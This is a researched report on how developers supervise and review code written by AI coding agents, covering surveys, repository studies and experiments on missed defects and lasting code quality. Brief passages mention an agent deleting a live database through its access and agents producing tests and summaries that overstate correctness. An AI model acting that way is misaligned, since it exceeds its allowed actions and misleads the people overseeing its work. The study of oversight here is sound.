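Lalit Maganti handed over much more at the start of building syntaqlite, a set of programming tools for the SQLite database. Maganti's *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (2026) describes delegating almost all the design and all the coding to Claude Code for most of January. By the end of the month, the project had a parser (a program that works out the structure of code), a formatter, a web demonstration and more than 500 tests.

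Maganti then read the code closely and found "complete spaghetti". Functions were in unrelated files, some files were several thousand lines long, and Maganti didn't understand large parts of the system that extracted the parser from SQLite's source. The tests had made the code seem sounder than it was. Several times, Maganti thought of a new test case and realised that the design of a whole component was wrong.

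Maganti threw the code away and started again, mostly in a different programming language. This time Maganti made the design decisions, reviewed every change and used the agent as "autocomplete on steroids". The first release came out in mid-March, after a total of about 250 hours of work.

The account also contains a good argument for delegating a lot to agents. Maganti had wanted these tools for eight years and believes they exist mainly because of AI. The discarded version showed that the approach could work, and many of its tests looked reusable. Maganti lost a month of spare time to overreach, which may have been worth it to get started. The damage would have been much greater if other people had already been relying on the code.

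Both developers discovered the problem because they eventually examined the code. People who never do are unlikely to write such accounts, so the published ones probably come mostly from those who recovered.

### Are developers too cautious?

Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from its autonomy data. It says models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI promote a similar view, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. All three companies gain when people delegate more, so the evidence deserves a close look. Anthropic's has three parts.

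The longest Claude Code turns kept getting longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked for longer. They could certainly have run for longer, but turn length doesn't show whether the results would have been any good.

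Data from Anthropic's own staff is better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Newer models became available during those months, so the figures don't show that the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

The third part compares those longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. Anthropic concedes that the two aren't directly comparable, since METR measures how long a task would take a person and Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. Another problem with the comparison is that few developers want work that fails half the time. With the same round value for steepness as before (b = 1), a five-hour horizon gives 95% reliability only on tasks that would take a person about 16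 minutes. A developer might sensibly keep Opus 4.5 to tasks of that size, even though this would leave most of its horizon unused.

Models have improved a lot since Anthropic published this argument in February, so developers who still split work to suit last year's agents are probably wasting time, particularly where good tests exist. But very large requests are still likely to fail on some kinds of project. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks in large software systems, the best agents resolved only 14% of the tasks.

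So underuse is plausible, especially among developers who know their code well and can check a result quickly, but Anthropic hasn't shown that it is the usual mistake. Overreach is easier to document in individual cases, and it is most likely among people working on subjects they don't know and experienced developers who let their reviews lapse. An average across all developers would describe few of them well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a survey of 203 agent users, that the autonomy people grant varies more between developers than between activities.

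The same developer can also make both mistakes. Most of the professionals Huang and colleagues observed worked on familiar code, where they took small steps and read everything. The three who left the implementation to the agent were doing unfamiliar work, where they were least able to notice its errors.

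## How much of the agent's work do developers review?

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 agent users, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Two surveys with ties to companies that sell code-checking tools found rates of 48% and 82% for similar habits. In one software company's records, people left written comments on only about a fifth of changes. These figures measure different things, partly because developers can check an agent's work at several points and in ways other than reading the code.

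### Where the checking happens

Park and colleagues divide the supervision of a coding agent into seven stages. They watched 19 developers work for about 40 minutes each, then asked each developer to draw a diagram of their own supervision process, and compared the diagrams with the observed sessions.

The developer starts with a plan, which also serves as the agent's instructions because the agent can act on ordinary language. While the agent works, the developer either monitors it by reading its reasoning and watching the files change, or waits. Some participants spent the wait setting up another agent's task, and one watched YouTube. When the agent finishes, the developer reviews the result. If something is wrong, they either correct the agent with a follow-up prompt or fix the problem themselves, and then review again. Some developers also update assets, such as the instruction files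 that agents read at the start of later tasks.

Participants counted reading the diff, running the tests and trying out the feature as review. One checked how many tests passed, then clicked around the feature to see if it broke. A developer can therefore finish the review stage without reading any code.

Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. In the 30 threads they coded first, 366 of the 1,114 relevant excerpts concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. Developers also handed review to other agents more often than any other stage. One developer ran separate passes for security, missing tests and overengineering, because a single reviewer covering everything gave generic advice. The researchers had picked the threads with the most material on supervision, so the counts don't measure how ordinary developers divide their time.

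In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced agent users and found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before the first prompt, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Much of this effort comes before the agent has written anything, so researchers who study only the finished code will miss it.

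The interviewed developers also found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers opt for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Relying on tests may be sensible when they cover what matters. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews with so few people can't establish how common it is to treat tests this way.

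For *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. The developers could run the researchers' 136 tests but couldn't read them. Afterwards, they explained what they had built, and the researchers graded the explanations against the code.

One developer passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, saying, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Nearly 30% of this developer's prompts had asked the agent to check its own work. Of the ten developers in the group, the five who understood their work least made such requests in 21.9% of prompts, compared with 15.2% for the other five. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance.

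The four developers who did well on both the tests and the explanations had the source code open for 1.5% of the session. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent and checked the running application more than the others did. Qiao and colleagues timed the inspection of proposed changes separately, so these developers may have spent more than 1.5% of the session reading code. Recordings also can't capture attention, since somebody may read a file without touching the mouse or leave it open while looking elsewhere.

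### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues collected 583 responses in August and September 2026, most of them through social media and referrals and the rest through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They discarded nearly two-thirds of the responses, first using simple rules to remove 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise invalid, including five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. They removed another 251 because the respondents finished in under 13 minutes, although the survey should have taken 20 to 30, and seven more after a manual check.

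This screening makes the remaining answers more believable, but the respondents may still not be typical. They were volunteers, half of them used agents every day, and Wu and colleagues didn't aim for a representative sample.

The 52% who reported careful review also decided for themselves what "carefully" meant. When asked how they reviewed agent-written code, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% tried to understand the approach. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). A developer can compare a feature with its requirements by using it, without reading the code. Developers who reviewed code carefully also didn't always review the agent's actions carefully before approving them.

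Sixty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Over half had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to many files, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2% said that reviewing agent-written code was generally not a challenge.

Of the ten supervision activities in the survey, respondents most often rated understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written as very or extremely demanding (59%). Keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents came next (58%), followed by dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Yet 83% said agents had reduced their workload. Both can be true because a developer may spend fewer hours on a task but find those hours harder.

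Older and more widely quoted figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on 1,149 responses from October 2025. According to Sonar, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it. Sonar benefits if readers conclude that developers check too little, because it sells SonarQube, a code-checking product that the report's final chapter calls "the essential verification layer for AI code".

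The 52% who don't always verify include any developer who checks everything except the occasional spelling correction. According to the headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code, which is a different and much more alarming claim. The 96% figure for developers who don't fully trust AI-generated code is also less striking than it looks, because a careful developer wouldn't fully trust a colleague's code, or their own.

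LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Sixty-eight per cent said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny.

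CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the LeadDev survey and benefits from its finding that 45% of respondents considered review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that nobody can read so much code line by line while doing the rest of their job, "so people skim". A team that skims all its AI-generated code could still truthfully report that it manually reviews all of it.

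The surveys disagree less than they appear to. Their samples differ, but much of the spread probably comes from how strict a habit each question described. In the surveys, 48% of respondents said they "always" verify the code, 52% said they "carefully" review most or all of it, and 82% said they manually review most or all of it. ITPro also cites a survey by the software company Cloudsmith in which 67% said they "actively" reviewed code before deployment.

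In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but the checks they described were largely the same for both. Only 7% of Wu and colleagues' respondents, however, said they reviewed pull requests containing a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as others, and 57% looked harder for changes that were needlessly large or complex. Both findings could be true if reviewers run the same checks but watch for different problems.

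### What the records show

Repository records avoid the risk that developers overstate how much they review, but they capture only review that leaves a trace. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

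By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

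The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. If both sets of figures start from the same point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, while the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

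A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, so the records don't show how much attention each change received. The company was also an extreme case. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and it measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which gave everyone a reason to approve them quickly.

Reviewers didn't check AI-written work less closely than other work. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size. Those with the company's AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8%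 more rounds of review with AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

Public projects show a similar pattern when agent-written and human-written pull requests are compared in the same repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review. Some projects record few reviews of anything, so this figure alone doesn't show that developers neglect agents' work. Duma and colleagues therefore also looked at repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests. The shares below are calculated from their counts for those repositories.

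| Recorded review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing agent-written and human-written pull requests about equally often, but their comments differed. About 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues counted "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") in the same category as detailed remarks on the code's design, so the remaining comments weren't all serious criticism.

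A missing review on GitHub doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Developers may read an agent's diff on their own machines before they open a pull request. If the owner of the web shop works alone and reads every line of the password reset, GitHub will still show no review.

### Did agents make review weaker?

The decline at He and colleagues' company coincided with both the arrival of agents and a demanding productivity target. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) tried to separate the effect of agents from other changes. The study used 11 measures to compare the behaviour of 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after their projects adopted agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

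This could be automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely after it has worked well, but reviews could also have changed for other reasons over the same period. Awan therefore tracked 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity and compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

The method subtracts the change in review time in projects without agents from the change in projects with them. To use invented numbers, suppose reviews fell from 30 minutes to 20 in projects with agents, and from 28 minutes to 19 in projects without them over the same period. Nine of the ten minutes saved in the projects with agents probably have some other cause, so only one can be attributed to agents. This reasoning holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents.

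In Awan's study, reviews also became faster and more permissive in the repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Pull request descriptions grew more in repositories with agents, becoming 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. Awan found no sign that developers were putting in less productive effort.

This is the best evidence against the idea that adopting an agent makes a project's reviewers careless. The positive results are harder to interpret because agents can write long descriptions and extra tests themselves.

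The comparison group may also have used more AI than it appeared to, because developers can run an agent privately and submit the code under their own names. A project full of such work might show no agent activity. If this was common, both groups changed partly because of AI, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would hide some of its effect. Awan's result is therefore evidence against visible agent adoption having a special effect, but it can't rule out that AI has weakened review across the industry.

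He and colleagues faced a similar problem within a single company. They used difference-in-differences to estimate how adopting AI affected each developer's output, the time their pull requests spent in review and the number of comments those pull requests drew. But the company's shift to automated review reached everyone at about the same time, so comparing developers who had adopted AI with colleagues who hadn't cancels out its effect. The study's figures show that a smaller share of changes got human review at this company, but not how much of the drop came from AI, the target or the company's decision to approve some changes automatically.

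### When answers and records disagree

A survey usually counts developers, while a repository study counts changes. Suppose eight people on a team of ten review everything carefully and finish two pull requests a week each. The other two skim and finish 17 each. In a survey, 80% of the team would truthfully say they review carefully, but only 16 of that week's 50 pull requests (32%) would have received careful review. The gap grows if the heaviest users of agents are also the least careful reviewers.

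Surveys and pull request records can also describe different reviewers. Wu and colleagues mostly asked developers about code from their own agents, while pull request records show what happens after a developer submits the change. If a developer reads a diff closely and a colleague then approves it without comment, the careful review would be correctly recorded in a survey and the silent approval in the repository.

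People tend to overstate their good habits, and anonymous surveys reduce that problem but don't remove it. But some respondents also admit to habits that a project's history wouldn't show. Half of those in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

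## When developers review, do they find the faults?

Developers can review a change carefully and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) planted faults in a coding agent's work to measure how often this happens. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and they were usually confident about the ones they missed.

### Planted faults in six small functions

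The 36 participants all knew some Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each used an agent to write six short functions, such as one for recording class attendance. Each task had written requirements and automated checks that the code had to pass before participants could submit it. Participants couldn't see what the checks tested, but were told that passing them confirmed only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

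The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Two of the six functions were correct and two contained a silent defect. The other two failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had really performed, and then did three more. (One participant didn't engage with a final task, which is why there are 71 attempts rather than 72.)

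The billing task was to write a function that turns a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member pays $40 and gets $40 back, the total should be zero, but this function returns 40.

Rerunning the example in the task description might not expose the fault, and asking the agent to check its own work might not either. A participant could write a sensible test with a cancelled charge and see it pass, because the function handled cancellations correctly. To find the fault, participants had to test a refund or read the lines that dealt with refunds, and notice that something was wrong. Then they had to repair it and check the repair.

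Nine of the 12 people who got the faulty billing function fixed it, making it the easiest of the six silent defects. The hardest was in a function that merged overlapping class times. It also merged classes that ran back to back, because the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only one of 12 people fixed it. Average confidence was 4.5 out of 5 on billing and 4.1 on class times, so participants had little idea how differently they had done. The 39% is an average over these six defects, and a different six could easily have given a much higher or lower figure.

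Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got. The 43 failures ended as follows.

| Where the attempt broke down | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

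Few people skipped checking, but more than half of the failures involved checks that weren't aimed at anything specific. One participant, for example, copied the instructions back to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. By contrast, another participant, whose function was supposed to treat capital and lowercase letters the same, noticed that the supplied example "did not test case-insensitive behavior", tested that behavior, and saw the code fail.

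### Confidence, time and warnings

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%), and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed it, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated their checking as more thorough for the one they fixed, and one did the reverse.

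Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but simply spending longer on a review may not help developers find more faults. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the code and testing the repair, which participants who noticed nothing had no reason to do. The slowest tasks also did not have the best results. Billing had the shortest average time of the six tasks. Participants spent two and a half minutes longer on the class times task, and nearly all of them missed its fault.

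Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. This fits automation complacency, since people seemed to relax after a single success.

The 9% looks too low to be explained by attention slipping back to normal after a correct task. Participants who got the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round fixed it 39% of the time, so detection should have fallen only to about that level. The gap remained after an adjustment for how hard each task was, but the 9% comes from six people, and chance probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

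Feedback between the rounds had a clearer benefit. After participants saw how their first three solutions performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before (92% and 91% of attempts), but more of those checks addressed the requirements, and participants interpreted the results better. Practice probably helped too, and one participant had started to suspect "a trap in the questions". Developers rarely get feedback this quickly in ordinary work. The owner of the web shop, for example, might not learn that a reset token can be reused until somebody exploits it.

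### Judging the agent's tests

Developers can avoid reading the code by having the agent write tests, but then somebody has to judge whether the tests are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) examined how well people judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, saw short Python functions with assertions that a language model had written about the functions' results, and had to say whether each assertion was correct. An incorrect assertion would raise an error even when the function had worked properly.

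Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. One function listed the items two lists had in common. Its incorrect assertion failed if a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the people who saw that assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version recognised it was right. Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not their judgment was correct.

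Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. When an explanation omitted part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation but more confident than with no explanation. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on an agent's summary of its own work.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers chose functions for which those models had written a wrong assertion. Developers using a current agent will probably see far fewer wrong assertions than these participants did, but the experiment gives no reason to think the remaining ones will be easier to spot.

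### Knowing less about the code

Code is easier to review if you understand it, and developers seem to understand code less when they let an agent write it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a web game, a version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. One group used an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject its changes. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only syntax help and generic snippets, so they had to write the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best models.

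The students had 50 minutes to build the game. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. They all used the chatbot for this part. The researchers hadn't told them in advance about the questions or the extra features.

The agent group finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements. A post on a blog for Codex users, also titled *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), gives the difference in accuracy as 35 percentage points. That figure is only a rough guide, because the post calls the chatbot a copilot and seems to count all 54 students as agent users.

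The agent group did worse on the questions about their code. The last row shows averages across the four kinds of question.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |
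| Average | 67% | 84% |

A student who guessed would pick the right snippet half the time, so the agent group could barely recognise their own code. But people remember what they typed, and a reviewer with the diff open doesn't need to recall its wording. It matters more that the agent group often didn't know what a piece of code was for. Predicting the effect of a change is probably the closest task to finding faults. The groups did about equally well at it, although Balepur and colleagues suspect that those questions were too easy.

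The groups also did about equally well at adding the new features. After adjustment for background knowledge, the agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. In Balepur and colleagues' statistical model, the agent group's better starting code added about 18 points and their weaker comprehension subtracted about 20, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The model relies on correlations, so it can't prove that weaker comprehension lowered the scores.

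Students who reviewed the agent's edits more actively understood their code better. On comprehension questions scored from 0 to 1, the six who at least once accepted edits automatically by sending another prompt averaged 0.615. The twenty who clicked "Accept All" at some point averaged 0.664, and the seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 0.777.

These groups are tiny, and they overlap because a student could use several methods. The file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a web programming quiz before the task (0.714, compared with 0.603 for those who auto-accepted), so they might have understood more even if they had auto-accepted. A regression that adjusted for quiz scores still linked file-by-file review to better understanding, but with only 27 students in the agent group, the result isn't conclusive. Even the file-by-file reviewers understood their code less well than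 the average student in the chatbot group.

Students in the agent group reported understanding their code less, and across both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, however, confidence was almost unrelated to whether the code was correct. Developers may be better at judging whether they understand code than whether it works.

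The students knew that they understood less, but this didn't put them off the agent. When rating what they would like to use in future, the chatbot group gave the agent 3.9 out of 5, the chatbot 2.7, and the option to switch between the two 4.1. One student who had used the agent wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar gap among 52 mostly junior software engineers. The engineers used Python regularly but had never worked with Trio, a library for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it, and some had an AI assistant that could supply the correct code on request. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

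The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Anthropic, which published the study, suggests that engineers without the assistant ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. Among those with the assistant, the four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%.

Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, objects that a group of two is statistically meaningless, that the quiz left out code writing, and that a 35-minute tutorial isn't the "skill formation" in the paper's title. The first and third objections are fair. Leaving out code writing matters less for review, since a reviewer mainly reads and debugs. A bigger limitation is that the engineers were learning something new, so the study can't show what happens when people delegate work they already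 know how to do.

### Larger changes

The programs in these experiments were small. Most research on how people review larger changes predates coding agents and concerns code that people wrote.

The best-known advice on change size comes from a study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco that ended in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines, and it recommends an absolute maximum of 400. Google's guidance, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), is slightly looser, with 100 lines usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. Van der Lee's pull request for the RocketSim editor added nearly 14,000 lines.

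The Cisco article is weak evidence. It came from the company that sold Cisco its review tool, and it refers readers to a book for its statistical methods. Nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, so finding fewer defects per line in large changes could mean that reviewers missed more, or that those changes had fewer per line to begin with, as when a developer renames something throughout a project.

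An experiment avoids that problem because the researchers know which defects the code contains. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, most of them professional developers, review one small code change and two larger ones. The participants performed significantly better on the small change.

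Reviewers also spread their attention unevenly across larger changes, and they tend to begin with the first file in the list. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. GitHub lists files alphabetically by default, so a file's name can affect whether a reviewer notices a fault in it.

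In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would cut them by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so comments are a poor measure of whether reviewers find faults.

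Rahman and colleagues also found that later bug fixes were least common for pull requests of around ten files, and more common for very small and very large ones. This doesn't show that small changes are risky, because the study counted a file as having a hidden bug if a later bug-fixing change involved it. By that measure, well over half of the files had one. Developers regularly fix bugs in a project's busiest files, however carefully they reviewed the earlier changes.

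Splitting up a large change may help less than the evidence on size suggests. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019), 28 professional developers and students reviewed changes to a small arcade game. Half received the changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two, each with its own subject. The second group raised fewer false alarms but did not find more defects than the first.

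With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Both groups also reviewed the same total amount of code. Incremental delegation may not reduce the amount of code to read either, but it lets the developer correct the first part before the agent builds on it. Di Biase and colleagues didn't test this possible advantage.

How widely a change spreads through a project may matter as much as its length. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught security defects with reviews that missed them. Reviewers missed more defects as the number of directories in a change rose, and this number was the best predictor among the nine factors that separated the two groups. They would have found it hard to review a password reset that touches the database, the login code, the email system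 and the web pages.

### Professionals and familiar code

Few participants in the recent experiments resembled a professional developer maintaining a project they know well. Such a developer has more at stake, and one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants admitted to checking less because the tasks "felt low stakes". A professional developer who knows the project probably also knows which requirements people tend to get wrong.

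Other features of the experiment made faults easier to find than they would be at work. Participants had a short function to review and a complete list of requirements. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. A developer whose agent has been right all week has less reason to look closely, and may have thousands of lines to read.

The evidence is mixed on whether more experienced programmers find more faults. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Among Kaufman and Murali's participants, neither years of programming nor knowledge of Python predicted who would spot a bad assertion.

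Knowing the particular code seems to help more. The Chromium OS reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect if they had reviewed the same file before. Those who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch one, perhaps because they had less time for each review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Thongtanunam and colleagues that modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

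Even so, professionals miss a lot in projects they know. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved changes. In one study that Rahman and colleagues cite, 75% of the defects reviewers found made the code harder to maintain but didn't affect what it did. Reviewers were missing faults long before agents wrote code, so a low detection rate for agents' work doesn't by itself show that developers have become careless.

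A developer may also know a project well without knowing the part an agent has just added. In an experiment reported in *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), 24 developers worked on existing code that was new to them. With GitHub Copilot's agent they finished 61.7% faster than with its chat assistant, and their code was not significantly more correct. They also shifted from working with the tool to passively supervising it. A developer who built a login page by hand may remember years later why each condition is there. If an agent writes the next version, the developer will know less about why it was written that way when reviewing a later change.

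## What damage follows from large, poorly reviewed changes?

Most of the documented damage is lost time for developers, extra work for their colleagues, and code that is harder to change. More dramatic failures also happen, but in one well-known case, where an agent deleted a live database, the agent's access mattered more than the size of any request.

Birgitta Böckeler, a programmer with more than 20 years' experience who writes for the consultancy Thoughtworks, spent several months using agents to change existing code. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), she sorts the agents' mistakes by how far their effects reach. The further the effects reach, the longer a team takes to notice the mistake.

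Some mistakes only waste time before a commit. When a build failed in Docker, a tool that packages software with what it needs to run, the agent changed the processor settings, but the actual cause was that the build was copying in packages made for a different type of processor. Böckeler recognised the problem and quickly redirected the agent. A less experienced developer might have lost much more time, though the failed build would still have shown that something was wrong.

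Other mistakes slow the team down. In one case, the agent rather than the developer made the task too large. While moving an application's user interface to new tools, it tried to convert every component at once instead of first getting one to work with the rest of the system. If the new tools had proved unsuitable, the team would have found out only after a lot of wasted work.

The longest-lasting harm is to the code. In one case, an agent built an interface component that the project already had. Both copies may work, but anyone who later changes one has to know about the other. Böckeler says problems like this can take weeks or months to surface, and that long experience helped most in spotting them.

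Böckeler caught these mistakes, so they show what review can prevent rather than what happens without it. They also date from March 2025, and current agents probably make fewer of them.

### Lasting effects on the code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured the long-term effects of adopting Cursor in 806 open-source projects, most of which adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption from the first Cursor settings file in the project and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that never added one. They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, as Awan did for code review.

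In the first month, the adopters made 55% more commits than they otherwise would have, by the study's estimate, and added three to five times as many lines. After the second month, there was no significant gain. But there were lasting increases of about 30% in warnings of possible faults from SonarQube, a code checker, and about 42% in its measure of how hard the code is to follow.

Larger programs produce more warnings and are more complex. When He and colleagues accounted for code size and other trends in a second model, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore probably came from more code rather than worse code.

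Complexity also seems to slow projects down later. According to the study's coefficients, doubling a project's complexity cuts the number of lines it adds the following month by about 39%. (The paper says 64.5%, apparently by mistake, since that is the increase a positive coefficient of the same size would produce.) By the same calculation, a 42% rise in complexity cuts the next month's lines by about 22%, which isn't enough to cancel the estimated boost from Cursor. He and colleagues suspect that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using the tool. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

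Three of the same researchers, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, then studied agents that submit their own pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) separates 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. The table compares the average changes after adoption in the two studies.

| Measure | Cursor adopters | Agent was the first AI tool | Agent followed an AI editor |
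|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

\* Not statistically significant.

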